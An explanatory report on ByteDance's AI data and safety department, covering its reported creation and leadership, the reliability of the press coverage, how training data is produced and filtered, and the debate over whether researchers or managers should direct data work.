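# ByteDance's AI data and safety department, reported in August 2026

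## What was reported, and how ByteDance's AI work is organised

ByteDance is the Chinese technology company that owns TikTok and Douyin, TikTok's counterpart in China. On 11 August 2026 Intelligent Emergence, a publication of the Chinese business-news company 36Kr, reported that ByteDance had recently created a top-level AI department. Its Chinese name, AI数据与安全, can mean either "AI data and safety" or "AI data and security". The department has the same rank as Douyin and the two departments that already handled ByteDance's AI work: Seed, which trains the models, and Flow, which builds products on them. Its head is Wang Yinglei, who came from TikTok and uses the English name Adam Wang.

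Most of what the public knows about the AI data and safety department comes from that one article, *继Seed、Flow后，字节又成立一个AI一级部门，直指「数据」*, by 36Kr (36氪). People close to the department told 36Kr that it would be a very large data team serving all of ByteDance's big models, with duties that include setting standards, finding suppliers and testing quality. The list of duties doesn't mention safety, though it ends with the Chinese for "and so on". Because the publicly reported duties are almost all data work, the department's purpose is open to debate.

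### Where the department sits

"Top-level department" translates 一级部门, literally "first-level department". Such a department is not part of another department, so a top-level data department does not have to report to whoever runs Seed, as a data team inside Seed would. In November 2026, DoNews' *字节组织架构新调整* relayed a report that ByteDance had set up a second-level department inside Seed for the engineers who let outside customers run its models as a paid service. The head of that department reports to another of the company's AI managers.

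The departments sit under Liang Rubo, ByteDance's chief executive and chair. An organisation chart of the company by The Information, an American technology publication, last updated in March 2025, showed 12 executives reporting to Liang, including TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew. By then the founder, Zhang Yiming, had no executive title or board seat, but he controlled the company through shares with extra votes. His opinions on how to train models therefore have more influence than his lack of a title suggests.

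Seed, the research lab, dates from early 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance restructures AI division, hiring new expert from Google amid DeepSeek pressure*. 36Kr reports that Seed and Flow were created as top-level departments at the end of 2023. The two dates can both be right if Seed began as a smaller team and became a top-level department later that year. In February 2025 the lab recruited Wu Yonghui, who had spent 17 years at Google, to lead its basic research. He reported directly to Liang instead of to Zhu Wenjia, Seed's head at the time, and later took over the whole lab.

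Flow makes consumer products, the best known of which is Doubao, an AI assistant for the Chinese market with an overseas version called Dola. The Douyin department runs the short-video app and is a large business with its own advertising and online shopping. ByteDance has thus put the people who buy and check training data at the same level on its organisation chart as one of its main sources of income.

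### What the data is for

Seed trains foundation models, which are large general models that can each support many products, such as a chat assistant, a coding tool and a service for business customers. Training has two broad stages. In pre-training, the model works through very large amounts of general text, images or video and learns to predict the parts it has not yet seen. In post-training, developers train the resulting model further on chosen examples, on people's judgements of its answers, and on tasks where they can score the result. The two stages need different kinds of data. A huge collection of web pages is useful for pre-training, but a few thousand worked solutions by specialists may matter more in post-training.

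Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. This gives the developer some of the benefit of data and work that the other model's developer has already paid for. Zhang told Seed's staff in late July 2026 that ByteDance would firmly refuse to do this, and 36Kr connected the new department to that refusal.

Alignment means making a model act as people intend and within the limits they set. Much of that work happens in post-training, using the same kinds of material that teach the model skills. An example of a good answer to a medical question can teach the model both some medicine and when to send the user to a doctor. A team that supplies post-training data is therefore involved in some alignment work, whether or not anyone has assigned it that job, though supplying examples is very different from deciding what they should teach.

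### The merged teams

ByteDance formed the department from existing groups. 36Kr named three and indicated that there were others. The one it described in detail is Global Data, which Fu Yue, a member of TikTok's founding team, set up in 2023 with about 100 people. Global Data first worked for the company's international products, including Dola and TikTok, and later also began buying training data for Seed and checking its quality. It was already a small data supply department, with its own product managers, data engineers, buyers, quality inspectors and a security-and-compliance function.

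The second group is DMC, a data platform that serves all of ByteDance. The third is AIDP, the AI data platform that belonged to Flow, a product department. Before the merger, both were doing AI data work alongside the first group, which has its roots in the overseas business, and 36Kr's sources said that much of the work overlapped.

Several of those sources placed the start of the merger, and the formal creation of the department, in early June 2026. The press found out in August, when the structure was still unfinished. According to *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data*, an edited translation by Cheng on KrASIA, which carries 36Kr's articles in English, ByteDance "is still clarifying the organizational structure and staffing". The Chinese version has 优化人员, "optimising personnel", a phrase that Chinese companies often use for cutting jobs. It is unclear whether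 ByteDance did cut jobs, but three teams with overlapping duties would be an obvious place for cuts.

The department's size is also unclear. 36Kr wrote that it is difficult to keep a data organisation of about a thousand people moving quickly. But it also reported that more than a thousand people were evaluating data for Seedance, ByteDance's family of video-generation models, without saying how many of them belonged to the new department. The figure of a thousand is best taken as an order of magnitude.

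The merger may not have brought all of ByteDance's data work together. In *梁汝波亲自挂帅大模型！字节跳动，组织架构调整*, published in the newspaper National Business Daily, 李 (2026) recalled press reports, also from August, that Seed had regrouped its foundation-model team into four departments, one of them for pre-training data. If both reports are right, Seed kept its own data department while ByteDance was building a larger, separate one. Neither report explains how the two departments divide the work.

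### Fu Yue and Wang Yinglei

Alongside the restructuring, Wang was to take over as head from Fu, who had run the data work since 2023 and was about to leave.

Fu's career before that was mostly in strategy and operations. 杨 (2026), in *消息称字节AI数据与安全负责人傅越将离职*, reported that Fu went from Peking University to the Boston Consulting Group, then took a business degree at MIT and a public administration degree at Harvard. Fu joined the Chinese technology company Tencent in 2017 as a deputy director of strategy research and moved to ByteDance in 2018. Fu worked first in TikTok's trust and safety department, which deals with harmful content and abuse and enforces the platform's rules, and then in TikTok's online shopping operations. According to 凤凰网科技's *曝字节AI数据安全负责人傅越将离职* (2026), a story from the technology channel of the Chinese news portal Phoenix, Fu left in May 2022 to start a company with colleagues,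 a platform for connecting flexible workers under the names Hawa and Bridgy. Fu came back in October 2023 to take charge of training data. That puts the founding of Global Data in the last three months of 2023, around the time Seed and Flow became top-level departments.

Wang ran TikTok's live streaming, which a person close to ByteDance told 36Kr was formerly one of TikTok's biggest sources of revenue. In August 2025 Chew merged TikTok's core product team with the product team for trust and safety, and put Wang in charge of the resulting "platform responsibility" team. Wang kept it through another reorganisation that October. According to the commentary *字节AI数据部门“升咖”，但还是没有交给科学家* (2026) by 字母榜 (Zimubang), his work there extended to content governance, safety and compliance. In the title, Zimubang complains that ByteDance had promoted its AI data department but still not given it to a scientist.

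Wang's and Fu's careers fit more than one account of the department. Each has managed large operations with many staff and suppliers, which is useful for buying data. Each has also worked in trust and safety, and neither comes from model research.

### How good the evidence is

36Kr attributed its report to unnamed people: "multiple independent sources", several people with knowledge of the matter and several people close to the department. It asked ByteDance to confirm the story but had received no reply when it published. That evening, 魏 (2026) wrote in the Beijing Business Today article *字节成立AI数据与安全部门* that the company had still not responded.

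Many outlets carried the news, but they were repeating one report, so their number adds little support. 凤凰网科技's *字节跳动成立AI数据与安全一级部门，王赢磊任负责人* (2026) credits Intelligent Emergence. The English-language site TechNode credits IT Home, another Chinese news site, for the same details. Cheng's version is a translation, and 字母榜's commentary two days later takes its facts about the department from 36Kr.

Some of the copies are also less reliable than the original. DoNews' *字节跳动成立AI数据与安全部门* (2026), a short item labelled as AI-generated, says ByteDance "formally" established the department on 11 August, the day of the news story, whereas 36Kr's sources said early June. The item also lists security and compliance among the department's duties. 36Kr's article mentions that work only when describing the old Global Data team. The work may well have moved across with the staff, but the DoNews item states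 this as fact, and it is the point that people disagree about.

The press also reported Fu's departure that day, apparently from a different source. 凤凰网科技 took the news from an account named Shen Xiaofei, and 杨 took it from another account that covers the big technology companies. Both stories describe Fu's undecided plans in nearly the same words, so they probably come from a single text. 凤凰网科技's story names Wang as Fu's successor and already gives Fu the title "head of AI data and safety", but it does not mention a new top-level department.

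Wang's appointment and the department's name have some support outside the 36Kr report, although the same insider could have been the source for every report. The promotion to the top level, the list of merged teams and the June date all rest on 36Kr alone. The title also suggests that the name is older than the August news. Fu may have led a lower-ranking unit with that name, which ByteDance then promoted, or may have led the merged department for its first two months, from June to August. The second explanation needs fewer assumptions, but nothing published rules out the first.

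ByteDance does not appear to have publicly confirmed or denied the August report, or explained why the department's name includes "safety". Its silence about a purchasing and data operation is not very surprising, since few companies want rivals to know how they get their data. ByteDance was more open about a different unit in October, when Seed set up a department for model alignment and for guarding against severe risks, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026). AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reports that Seed spoke of a long-term investment in AI safety and advertised for 10 researchers.

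### Safety or security

The Chinese word is *anquan* (安全), which can mean either "safety" or "security". It is used for food safety, network security and TikTok's "trust and safety" (信任与安全). A translator into English has to choose between the two senses, which a Chinese reader does not have to do.

Cheng calls it an "AI data and security unit", while TechNode calls it a department for "AI data and safety". Both translations are acceptable, but English readers will probably take the first to be about leaks, hacking and the handling of personal information, and the second to be about harmful content or, if they follow the AI field, the alignment of powerful models.

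The department's name is also grammatically ambiguous. "AI" could apply only to "data", so that the department handles AI data and, separately, some kind of safety. It could also apply to both nouns, which would give the department a part in AI safety. 凤凰网科技's story about Fu uses the phrase inconsistently. The headline drops the character for "and", which turns his title into "head of AI data security", while the text keeps it. It is unclear from the name alone whether the department works on alignment, data protection, both or neither.

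### The December reorganisation

On 8 December 2026 Liang announced a much wider reorganisation in a letter to all staff, which appears in 大厂日爆's *字节梁汝波发全员信* (2026). Liang took over the Seed Model department himself, and the letter names nine people who now report to him, including Wu Yonghui, Zhu Wenjia and Adam Wang.

This is very likely the Wang of the August report, but the letter gives no job title and does not mention the AI data and safety department. The sentence could mean that ByteDance had moved the data department into Seed Model, under Liang, or that Wang still ran a separate department and Liang listed all the senior AI managers who report to him together for convenience. The names of the units that ByteDance created inside the lab in October and November begin with "Seed Model-", and no published account gives the data department that prefix, which slightly favours the second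 reading, at least up to November. The press did not pursue the question. 李 named four of the nine and covered the rest with "and others", and *梁汝波亲自下场，字节大换血* (2026), from the business site Huxiu (虎嗅), leaves Adam Wang out of its list.

Liang wrote that ByteDance's core businesses should organise by function instead of as separate business units, because its apps and AI products all draw on the same computing, algorithms, data and training systems. Either a single data department for the whole company or a data department inside an enlarged Seed Model would fit that principle. If ByteDance chose the second in December, the department was Seed's equal for about six months after the June merger.

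## The view that it is a central supplier of training data

According to 36Kr's sources, the AI data and safety department supplies "cross-modal" data, meaning text, code, images, sound, video and anything else ByteDance's models use. On this view, the model teams are the department's customers, and any safety work it does is part of delivering data they can use.

The best evidence for this view is that the department's reported duties closely match how ByteDance had just built its most successful model, Seedance 2.0. Cheng, in *How Seedance put ByteDance back in the AI race*, an English version of a July 2026 36Kr article, lists the data work behind such a model as standards, synthesis, sourcing, annotation, cleaning and evaluation. A month later, 36Kr reported nearly the same duties for the new department. ByteDance may have set up the department to apply a method that worked for one model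 to all of them. But one reporter, Deng Yongyi, worked on both articles, so the resemblance could partly come from the reporting.

Another argument is that a central department has less reason to favour one model team's data requests, because it doesn't belong to any of the teams. Those building language, video and coding models need very different data, and they compete for the same money and suppliers. 字母榜 compares the department to a manufacturer's supply chain, in which engineers place orders and the data team finds the materials, organises production and checks the goods.

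### The steps of data production

Data production starts with a weakness in a model and ends with a test of whether new data has fixed it. ByteDance hasn't published the department's procedures, but Seed's technical reports describe most of the steps. A hypothetical batch of programming tasks can show how the steps fit together. All its numbers are invented, but the details about Seed's models are real.

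Suppose a coding model is good at fixing bugs in a single file but fixes only 100 of the 500 multi-file bugs that evaluators give it. The evaluators have found a gap in its abilities. Sometimes a gap is visible in the dataset before anyone tests the model. For *Seedance 1.0* (2025), Seed counted how often its video clips showed different subjects, actions, styles and types of motion. It then cut back the most common categories and looked for more of the rare ones.

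The team next has to write a standard that describes what a good item looks like. For the programming batch, each task must include a working software project, a bug report in ordinary language, and automatic tests that fail before the bug is fixed and pass afterwards. Standards are harder to write for video. In *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025), Seed noted that several leading models produced slow motion, which made their videos look more stable but less lively. A standard that rewarded only stability would have favoured those models, so Seed also scored "vividness" and wrote the criteria with film directors. These criteria were for judging finished videos, but a buyer of training clips would face the same problem.

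The team then collects 40,000 possible tasks from public code and pays a supplier's programmers $150 per task to write another 2,000, for a total of $300,000. Seed collected public code on a much larger scale for *Seed-Coder* (2025), a family of small coding models that it released openly. It gathered 74 million commits, which are saved changes to a program with a note explaining each one, from 140,000 projects. To keep out abandoned and trivial projects, it accepted only those with at least 100 stars (a kind of bookmark), 10 copies by other users, 100 commits and 100 days of maintenance.

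Video models require more purchased data. According to Cheng, Seedance used almost no data from Douyin, despite the app's enormous supply of clips. Instead, the company bought large amounts of film and television material and used language models to break it down into scripts and storyboards. This supports the supplier view by suggesting that even ByteDance can't get all the data it needs from its own apps.

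Annotation means adding information that the raw data doesn't contain. For the programming tasks, engineers mark which files matter, explain the repair and rate its difficulty. For video, much of the work is writing captions. People wrote detailed descriptions of selected clips for *Seedance 1.0*, and Seed trained a captioning model on them to describe the rest. Later in training, annotators compared videos and chose the best and worst on one quality at a time, such as motion. The best video also had to be at least as good as the worst on every other quality, so that the video model wouldn't learn to improve one at the expense of the others.

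Some data is easier to generate than to find. In the example, a model writes 30,000 variations on the existing tasks. For one version of *Seed-Coder*, Seed built a set of about three million instructions and answers, mostly with models. It found that model-written instructions are usually tidy and complete, while real users write more casually, so it collected a range of writing styles for the models to imitate. For another version, it trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a model from a rival Chinese company. Training on another model's output in this way is called distillation. 36Kr says Seed has rejected distillation since its founding, but this was at least one exception.

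The team now has 72,000 tasks, many of them useless. Removing duplicates leaves 45,000. In more than half of those, the software project doesn't run, and removing them leaves 20,000. The team also has to remove 500 that overlap with the bugs evaluators use as a test, because a model trained on the answers will score well without having improved. That leaves 19,500.

Actual losses can be much larger. For the code files in *Seed-Coder*, removing duplicates and files with syntax errors cut the raw data by about 98%. Seed searched for exact copies and near-copies, such as the same file with a few lines changed. To keep its tests valid, it also removed any item that shared a run of ten words with one of the main benchmarks. Cleaning video takes more steps. For *Seedance 1.0*, software cut long videos into clips of at most 12 seconds, cropped out logos and subtitles, and removed blurry, static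 or harmful material. It then grouped clips with similar content and kept only the best of each set of near-duplicates.

The remaining code may still be bad. Seed gives the example of a short program meant to describe the temperature in words. It has clear comments and a sensible layout, so a simple rule that looks for these would accept it. But it prints "Freezing" only if the temperature is both below 0 and above 1, which is impossible.

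Seed solved this by having a model grade the code. Seed sampled 222,066 code files and asked DeepSeek-V2-Chat, an earlier model from the same rival, to score each from 0 to 10 for readability, modularity, clarity and reusability. It then trained a much smaller model to predict those scores, ran it over the whole collection and discarded roughly the lowest-scoring 10%. On 1,178 test files, the small model's scores differed from DeepSeek's by 0.91 points on average. The small model therefore predicted DeepSeek's scores fairly accurately, but those scores could themselves be wrong. When Seed used a model to score web pages, it found that shopping and documentation sites got high marks because they were neatly formatted, while forums with valuable discussions got low ones. Seed had to set different thresholds for different types of site.

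An advantage of programming tasks is that a computer can check the answers. The team runs every repair in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no harm, and then has the current model attempt each task eight times. The team drops the tasks the model always solves, because it would learn nothing more from them, and those it never solves, because they are too hard or broken. That leaves 6,000 of the original 72,000 tasks.

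The last step is a trial training run. The team trains copies of a small model with the same amount of computing and gives each copy different data:

| Data used in the trial (invented numbers) | Bugs fixed out of 500 |
|---|---|
| The old data only | 105 |
| The old data and the new batch, without the bought tasks | 125 |
| The old data and the whole new batch | 135 |

The whole batch adds 30 fixes, 10 of which come from the $300,000 of bought tasks. A manager who has to justify the spending can compare that with what other projects would deliver for the same money. But ten bugs out of 500 could easily be luck, so the team would have to repeat the trial or use a bigger test before drawing conclusions about the supplier. Seed made a real comparison of this type for *Seed-Coder*, tracking benchmark scores during pre-training for data filtered only by minimal rules and for data that had also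 passed through its model-based filters. It presented the results as evidence that the filters work.

These steps depend on one another. A vague standard leads to bad purchases, and without a trial run nobody knows whether the purchases helped. This is a good reason to put the whole process under one manager, though that manager could also work inside the research lab (see the next section).

### Staff and budget

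The main figures for ByteDance's data work first appeared in *毛利率或达90%，中国第一台大模型印钞机启动了* (张 and 邓, 2026) on 7 July 2026, five weeks before the news of the department. The figures therefore describe the teams around particular models, not the department. The English versions of July and August also translate some of them differently.

| What 36Kr reported | Chinese wording | English versions |
|---|---|---|
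| People evaluating data for Seedance | 上千人 (a thousand or more) | "more than 1,000" in both |
| Data staff for each Seedance algorithm engineer | 十余位 (ten-odd) | July: "more than a dozen"; August: "more than ten" |
| Data budget for world models and coding models, early 2026 | 超过千万美元级别 (above the ten-million-dollar level) | July: "exceeded USD 10 million"; August: "an eight-figure USD sum" |

The budget is the vaguest of the three. An eight-figure sum could be as much as $99 million, while "exceeded USD 10 million" suggests a little over $10 million. The Chinese text gives a minimum but no maximum, and 36Kr added that the teams could ask for more at any time. The figure covers only coding models and world models, which learn to predict how an environment changes. It is probably for outside purchases rather than wages, since paying a thousand employees only $10,000 each would use up $10 million.

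The staffing figures are hard to reconcile. According to Cheng's July version, Seedance had only a dozen core algorithm engineers. With ten to twenty data staff each, they would have had 120 to 240 people supporting them, far fewer than a thousand. The ratio may also include engineers outside the core group, or most of the evaluators may not have been assigned to particular engineers.

It's also unclear what the thousand people evaluate. 36Kr calls the work "model data evaluation" and compares the group with the evaluation teams at video start-ups, which have a few dozen people. Some of them may be judging the videos Seedance produces rather than the clips it is trained on. Seed's reports show that it needs people for both. *Seedance 2.0* (2026) describes using software to measure qualities such as motion stability, and experts to judge aesthetics without knowing which model made each video.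 Seed also asked evaluators to tell Seedance's videos from real ones and used the results to adjust the model's visual style.

By contrast, *Seed-Coder* lists about 30 contributors, and Seed wrote that it aimed to minimise human involvement in preparing the data. It argued that rules written by experts are subjective and expensive to maintain across many programming languages, whereas a model can apply the same standard to billions of files. The number of people needed for data work therefore depends heavily on the type of data, because software can test whether a program runs but is much worse at judging whether a fight scene looks convincing. If the department serves every model, the ratio of staff to engineers at Seedance is probably a poor guide to how many people the department needs overall.

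According to 36Kr, several people in the industry called the success of Seedance 2.0 "a victory for data", and this made ByteDance more determined to invest in data. In Seed's own evaluation of videos made from text prompts, 98% of Seedance 2.0's scored at least 3 out of 5 for motion, compared with 47% for version 1.5. But ByteDance also changed other things. Zeng Yan, who leads Seedance, had pushed for a much larger model, of at least 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and a person familiar with the project credited both the model's size and the richness of the data. No published test separates their effects. ByteDance's managers may well believe that data made the difference. That belief would be enough to explain the new department, even if it is only partly right.

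36Kr also reported two management practices in the data teams. The first is the 赛马机制, or "horse-racing mechanism", which Cheng explains as giving the same problem to parallel teams and comparing their results. The teams specialise in areas such as world models, code and difficult academic subjects, so presumably more than one works in each area. The second is a mandatory return-on-investment calculation for every data project. 36Kr doesn't give a formula or a minimum return, and as the programming example shows, it can be difficult to tell how much of a model's improvement came from one purchase. Both practices fit the supplier view well because they are typical of a large operation that expects to account for its spending.

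### The duplication that the merger is meant to end

Before the merger, several ByteDance teams had each begun to buy data, organise annotation, build datasets and check quality, though they served different customers. They included the three merged teams that 36Kr named and the data teams for different models within Seed. The clearest account of this overlap is 超聚焦's *10万亿参数大模型还没影，字节先造了个一级部门* (2026), a commentary on the technology site DoNews.

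This can waste money, because two teams may pay for the same dataset or bid against each other for the same supplier. Such bidding matters more when good suppliers are scarce, and a person in the industry told 36Kr that big technology companies now buy periods of exclusive access to datasets or to a supplier's key staff. Separate teams also set their own standards, so one team may be unable to use data that another has bought. And if each team cleans only its own collection, nobody notices when the same material enters a model's training twice, or when one team buys the questions that another uses as a test.

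These costs are plausible, but nobody has published an example of ByteDance incurring one, or an estimate of what the merger would save. The overlap is better supported, since 36Kr's sources also described it. The merger may not have ended all of it, though, because Seed seems to have kept its own data department.

The horse-racing system also deliberately creates new duplication. That isn't necessarily a contradiction, because two teams trying different approaches to the same problem under one manager can share suppliers and compare results. This is harder for teams in different departments, which may not know about each other. But ByteDance has had mixed experience with internal competition. Cheng's July version describes an earlier period in which two separate groups trained video models and initially chose the wrong architecture. It also reports that Seed, where the model researchers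 work, later reduced competition between teams working in the same technical direction, a practice the data teams have now adopted.

### Can a large supplier be fast enough?

The main practical objection comes from 36Kr itself, which doubts that so large an organisation can move quickly enough, because the data that is scarcest today may lose its value within six months. 字母榜 suggests an even shorter period, lasting only until the next training run.

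*Seed-Coder* shows one way data loses value. Seed trained the reasoning version by having it attempt problems and rewarding correct answers, and removed problems that the model already solved more than 87.5% of the time. As a model improves, more of its training problems pass that threshold. An expensive set of tasks can therefore become useless once the model has learned the skill involved, whether from those tasks or from other data.

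If the programming batch took two weeks to specify, four to put under contract, eight to write, four to clean and test, and two for the trial run (all invented numbers), it would take 20 of the 26 weeks that 36Kr's warning allows. According to Cheng, ByteDance began investing in the training of Seedance 2.0 in December 2025, and Seed released it in China in early February 2026. On the same schedule, data ordered that December would have arrived months after the release.

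A central supplier can save time by keeping contracts open with suppliers, reusing standards and tools, and having specialists ready before anyone places an order. These resources keep their value longer than any one dataset. 36Kr reports that Tencent has offered ByteDance's data staff up to three times their pay, which suggests that Tencent agrees. The six-month figure is a journalist's estimate, and it probably applies better to programming puzzles than to high-quality film footage. However, a requirement to calculate the return on every project could slow the department down, especially for new types of data whose value nobody can yet predict.

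Seedance 2.0 suggests that a large data operation can be fast, because ByteDance built it quickly with a thousand or more people evaluating data. But those people worked closely with the engineers. Cheng reports that one member of the algorithm team was responsible for dealing with the data team and knew exactly what the training required, and that the engineers constructed and cleaned some of the data themselves. The merger could make this collaboration harder by putting the data staff and the engineers in different top-level departments, so the distance between the two groups may affect speed more than the number of people does.

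## The view that researchers should direct data work

Two days after news of the department broke, 字母榜 asked why ByteDance had raised AI data to the same level as Seed without putting a model researcher in charge. The company had twice chosen leaders from operations and platform governance, first Fu Yue and then Wang Yinglei. 字母榜 worries that a large, specialised data operation will drift away from the research it is supposed to serve, though it doesn't call either leader unsuitable and makes a case for choosing managers.

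ByteDance does give researchers power elsewhere. Wu Yonghui, who heads Seed, previously held the senior technical rank of Google Fellow. The criticism is about the separation between Wu's lab and Wang's department, and what gets lost when a request for data passes from one to the other.

### Why handovers might matter

This view rests on the claim that choosing what data to make is now part of research. When a lab mainly needed more web pages, it could ask a data team to collect them. Choosing data for a model that already does most tasks well is harder, because someone first has to work out why it fails at the rest. 字母榜 lists several questions that a lab can no longer settle by sending a data team an order, such as which ability the next round of training should add and why the last batch of data worked.

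Reinforcement learning environments are a good example. These are simulated workplaces, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, where a model attempts tasks and receives a score. Whoever builds one decides what counts as success, and the model learns to meet that definition even where it is mistaken.

The next step in the argument is that every handover between teams delays or distorts the lesson from a training run. In the previous section's hypothetical programming tasks, suppose a researcher reads the model's failed attempts and sees that it can repair the right files but rarely finds them. If the order that reaches the supplier only asks for "multi-file repairs", the supplier's programmers may write bug reports that name the files. Every task would then pass the quality checks without teaching the model to find the files itself. The researcher would probably notice this in the first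 ten samples, whereas a buyer might not find out until after the trial training run.

Handovers take time even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose that diagnosing a weakness, making the data and testing it takes six weeks, and that passing the job between teams adds four (both numbers are invented). In 26 weeks, a single team can finish four rounds while divided teams finish only two, so the single team learns from twice as many training runs.

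字母榜 concludes that the people who diagnose the model's weaknesses should also design its data. Those people can also decide whether to fix a weakness with data or by changing the training method or the model itself, which may work better. A data department is poorly suited to make that decision because it can only offer data.

These arguments are about who designs the data, and the head of the department doesn't necessarily do that. Wang could run the purchasing while Seed's researchers write every standard. Nobody has reported whether ByteDance kept the close collaboration between engineers and data staff that produced Seedance 2.0. If it did, Wang's background matters much less than 字母榜 suggests.

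### DeepSeek's researchers

字母榜's main example of the alternative is DeepSeek, where it believes the same people find a model's problems, design the next data, train the model and study the results. Its evidence is a remark by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng (not to be confused with Liang Rubo, ByteDance's chief executive), at a meeting with investors. Leaked minutes of the meeting circulated in late July 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. Neither DeepSeek nor Liang Wenfeng has confirmed that the minutes are genuine.

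Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* gives a longer extract in English. In it, Liang says that half of DeepSeek's core researchers are labelling data, and that solving AI currently comes down to this work. 字母榜 reported the remark correctly, but the reason Liang gives is cost. He says that high-end annotation is as expensive in China as in the United States, and that DeepSeek couldn't afford to invest in it as American companies do, so it started with the cheaper data.

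He doesn't mention shorter feedback loops. DeepSeek may well benefit from them, but his remark doesn't show that the company compared two ways of organising data work and preferred this one. A richer company with the same facts could decide to hire more annotators.

Another investor asked whether DeepSeek would spend more on post-training after raising the money. Liang Wenfeng said it would, but that the bottleneck for high-quality annotation was time, not capital. He said Chinese companies had been working on it for only about half a year, and he expected them to be fairly good at it within another year. His answer supports both sides a little, because researchers may speed up each round of data, but companies also hire experienced managers to build operations like annotation quickly.

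DeepSeek is also much smaller than ByteDance. LabIndex's *DeepSeek Before V4* describes a research team of a little over 100 people, with a few dozen each working on model architecture, infrastructure and data. So even DeepSeek has a data group, although the boundaries between the groups are blurred. Half of its core researchers would be a few dozen people at most, few enough to talk to each other every day. ByteDance had at least a thousand people evaluating data for Seedance alone.

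DeepSeek's researchers also have fewer kinds of data to think about. In the Chinese transcript, Liang Wenfeng says the company won't work on video generation or 3D models because he doesn't think they have much to do with reaching general intelligence, so DeepSeek has no video team competing with its language team for data. He also says that some departments, which he doesn't name, will need a fairly strict hierarchy as the company grows, and that he is already making changes because a lot of work can't move forward otherwise.

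### Tencent and Alibaba

字母榜 also points to Tencent, which put its model research under Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, during 2026. In March it dissolved its AI Lab, founded in 2016, and moved some of the staff to Hunyuan, Yao's large-model team, according to Caixin Global's *Tencent Folds AI Lab Into Hunyuan Team in Major AI Overhaul* (2026). On 23 July it merged its language-model and multimodal departments into one foundation model department. National Business Daily reported that this put Yao in charge of all of Tencent's basic model development, covering text, images, video, speech and 3D.

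These changes brought the model teams together, but they don't appear to have put data under the same person. In a 2025 reorganisation, Tencent had put a separate Data Platform Department in charge of managing training data (Shenzhen Daily, *Tencent restructures AI unit*, 2025). That December it created an AI Data department to build data and evaluation systems for its large models. 李 (2025), in *架构重组、引入OpenAI顶尖人才 腾讯的AI战略要变了?*, reported that Yao would head the language-model department and AI Infra, which builds the systems for training and running models, but did not say Yao would also head AI Data. National Business Daily's account of the July merger doesn't mention Yao taking it over either.

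Tencent may therefore resemble ByteDance more than 字母榜 suggests, with a researcher running the models and a separate department handling the data. Yao still seems to have influenced the data. According to GMT8 Press (2026), Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, said in June 2026 that much of Tencent's earlier training data was not of high quality, and that Yao had therefore done a lot of work early on. This supports the claim that researchers should judge data, though Yao didn't need to manage the buyers to do so.

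The most useful part of the Tencent example is Hy3, a language model that the company improved between a preview and a full release. Tencent's *Hy3*, the page that accompanies the model, describes gathering feedback from more than 50 products and then training further on better data. These are the results from Tencent's internal tests:

| Problem | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations (made-up information) | 12.5% | 5.4% |
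| Commonsense errors | 25.4% | 12.7% |
| Problems in conversations of several turns | 17.4% | 7.9% |

Tencent credits finer data cleaning for some of this, but it also changed the training methods, so the figures don't show how much the data contributed. The dates are more informative. Tencent (2026) puts the preview on 23 April and the full release on 6 July, 74 days later. That was before the July merger and about half a year after Tencent set up AI Data as a separate department. If AI Data worked on Hy3, as its duties suggest, a fairly fast loop is possible between separate departments. Many of the weaknesses were also found through Tencent's products, so the researchers relied on other teams for information from the start.

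The third comparison is with Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. According to 字母榜, the researcher Lin Junyang led it directly, and his authority expanded from model development to a wider range of models and products before he left the company. But 字母榜 doesn't explain who designed or bought Qwen's training data, so this example is mostly about the standing of researchers in general. Lin's departure also points to a risk, since a system that relies on one researcher's judgement can suddenly lose it.

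### The case for a manager

字母榜 itself makes much of the best case for ByteDance's choice. A central department's neutrality depends on its head, and a researcher usually has a speciality. Someone from language modelling might sincerely believe that text and code matter most and give those teams the best suppliers. Even if there was no favouritism, the video team might suspect it. A professional manager has less of a stake in these disputes.

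The work also requires skills that researchers may not have. Before buying film footage, somebody has to establish who owns the rights and whether the licence covers training. Recordings of real people raise privacy questions. If a supplier employs hundreds of annotators, somebody has to check that they apply the standard consistently. Knowing how to design a model helps little with any of this, and a researcher who took on the job would have less time for research.

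The market for training data supports this reply. 字母榜 cites a report by The Information that Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce such data, had annualised revenue of more than $2 billion in June 2026. Its main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Google was also reportedly negotiating to pay the start-up Mechanize more than $1.5 billion for virtual work environments. Leading research labs are therefore willing to have another company produce their data, which separates research from data work more than having two departments under one chief executive does. But their researchers may still write the specifications and reject bad samples, so these purchases support outsourcing the production of data more than the choice of it.

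The two views are partly compatible, since researchers could specify the data and inspect early samples while managers handle contracts, staff and delivery. They conflict when a researcher wants an unusual dataset that does badly in the department's return-on-investment calculation. A department run by a researcher might buy the data on a hunch, whereas a manager might refuse and leave the researcher to appeal to someone above both of them. Liang Rubo, the chief executive, could settle such a dispute, but he couldn't do so for every dataset.

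字母榜's criticism is therefore probably strongest for new and difficult kinds of data, where most of the work is writing the specification. It is weaker for film footage or routine annotation, where a data team can reuse a good standard many times.

### Evidence that could settle the question

The three comparisons can't show which structure works better. The companies differ in size, money, products and models, and 字母榜 chose them because they gave researchers power, without looking for companies where that had failed. Tencent also changed several things at once. It rebuilt its training infrastructure from late January 2026, and KrASIA's *Tencent’s Hunyuan may shift toward world models after leadership change* describes Yao reviewing teams across the organisation while senior researchers came and went. If Tencent's models keep improving, the reason could be better infrastructure or better researchers.

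Internal ByteDance figures would be much more useful. The most direct measure is the time between diagnosing a weakness and testing a dataset meant to fix it, before and after the June merger. Tencent's 74 days is the closest public figure, but it covers a whole release and is counted from the preview rather than from a diagnosis.

Measuring speed alone could be misleading, because a department can deliver the wrong data quickly. ByteDance would also need to know how many datasets improved the model in a trial run, what they cost, and who specified them. If datasets specified by researchers improved the model much more often than others, that would support 字母榜's view. If they did no better and took up a lot of researchers' time, ByteDance would have good reason to leave that work to managers.

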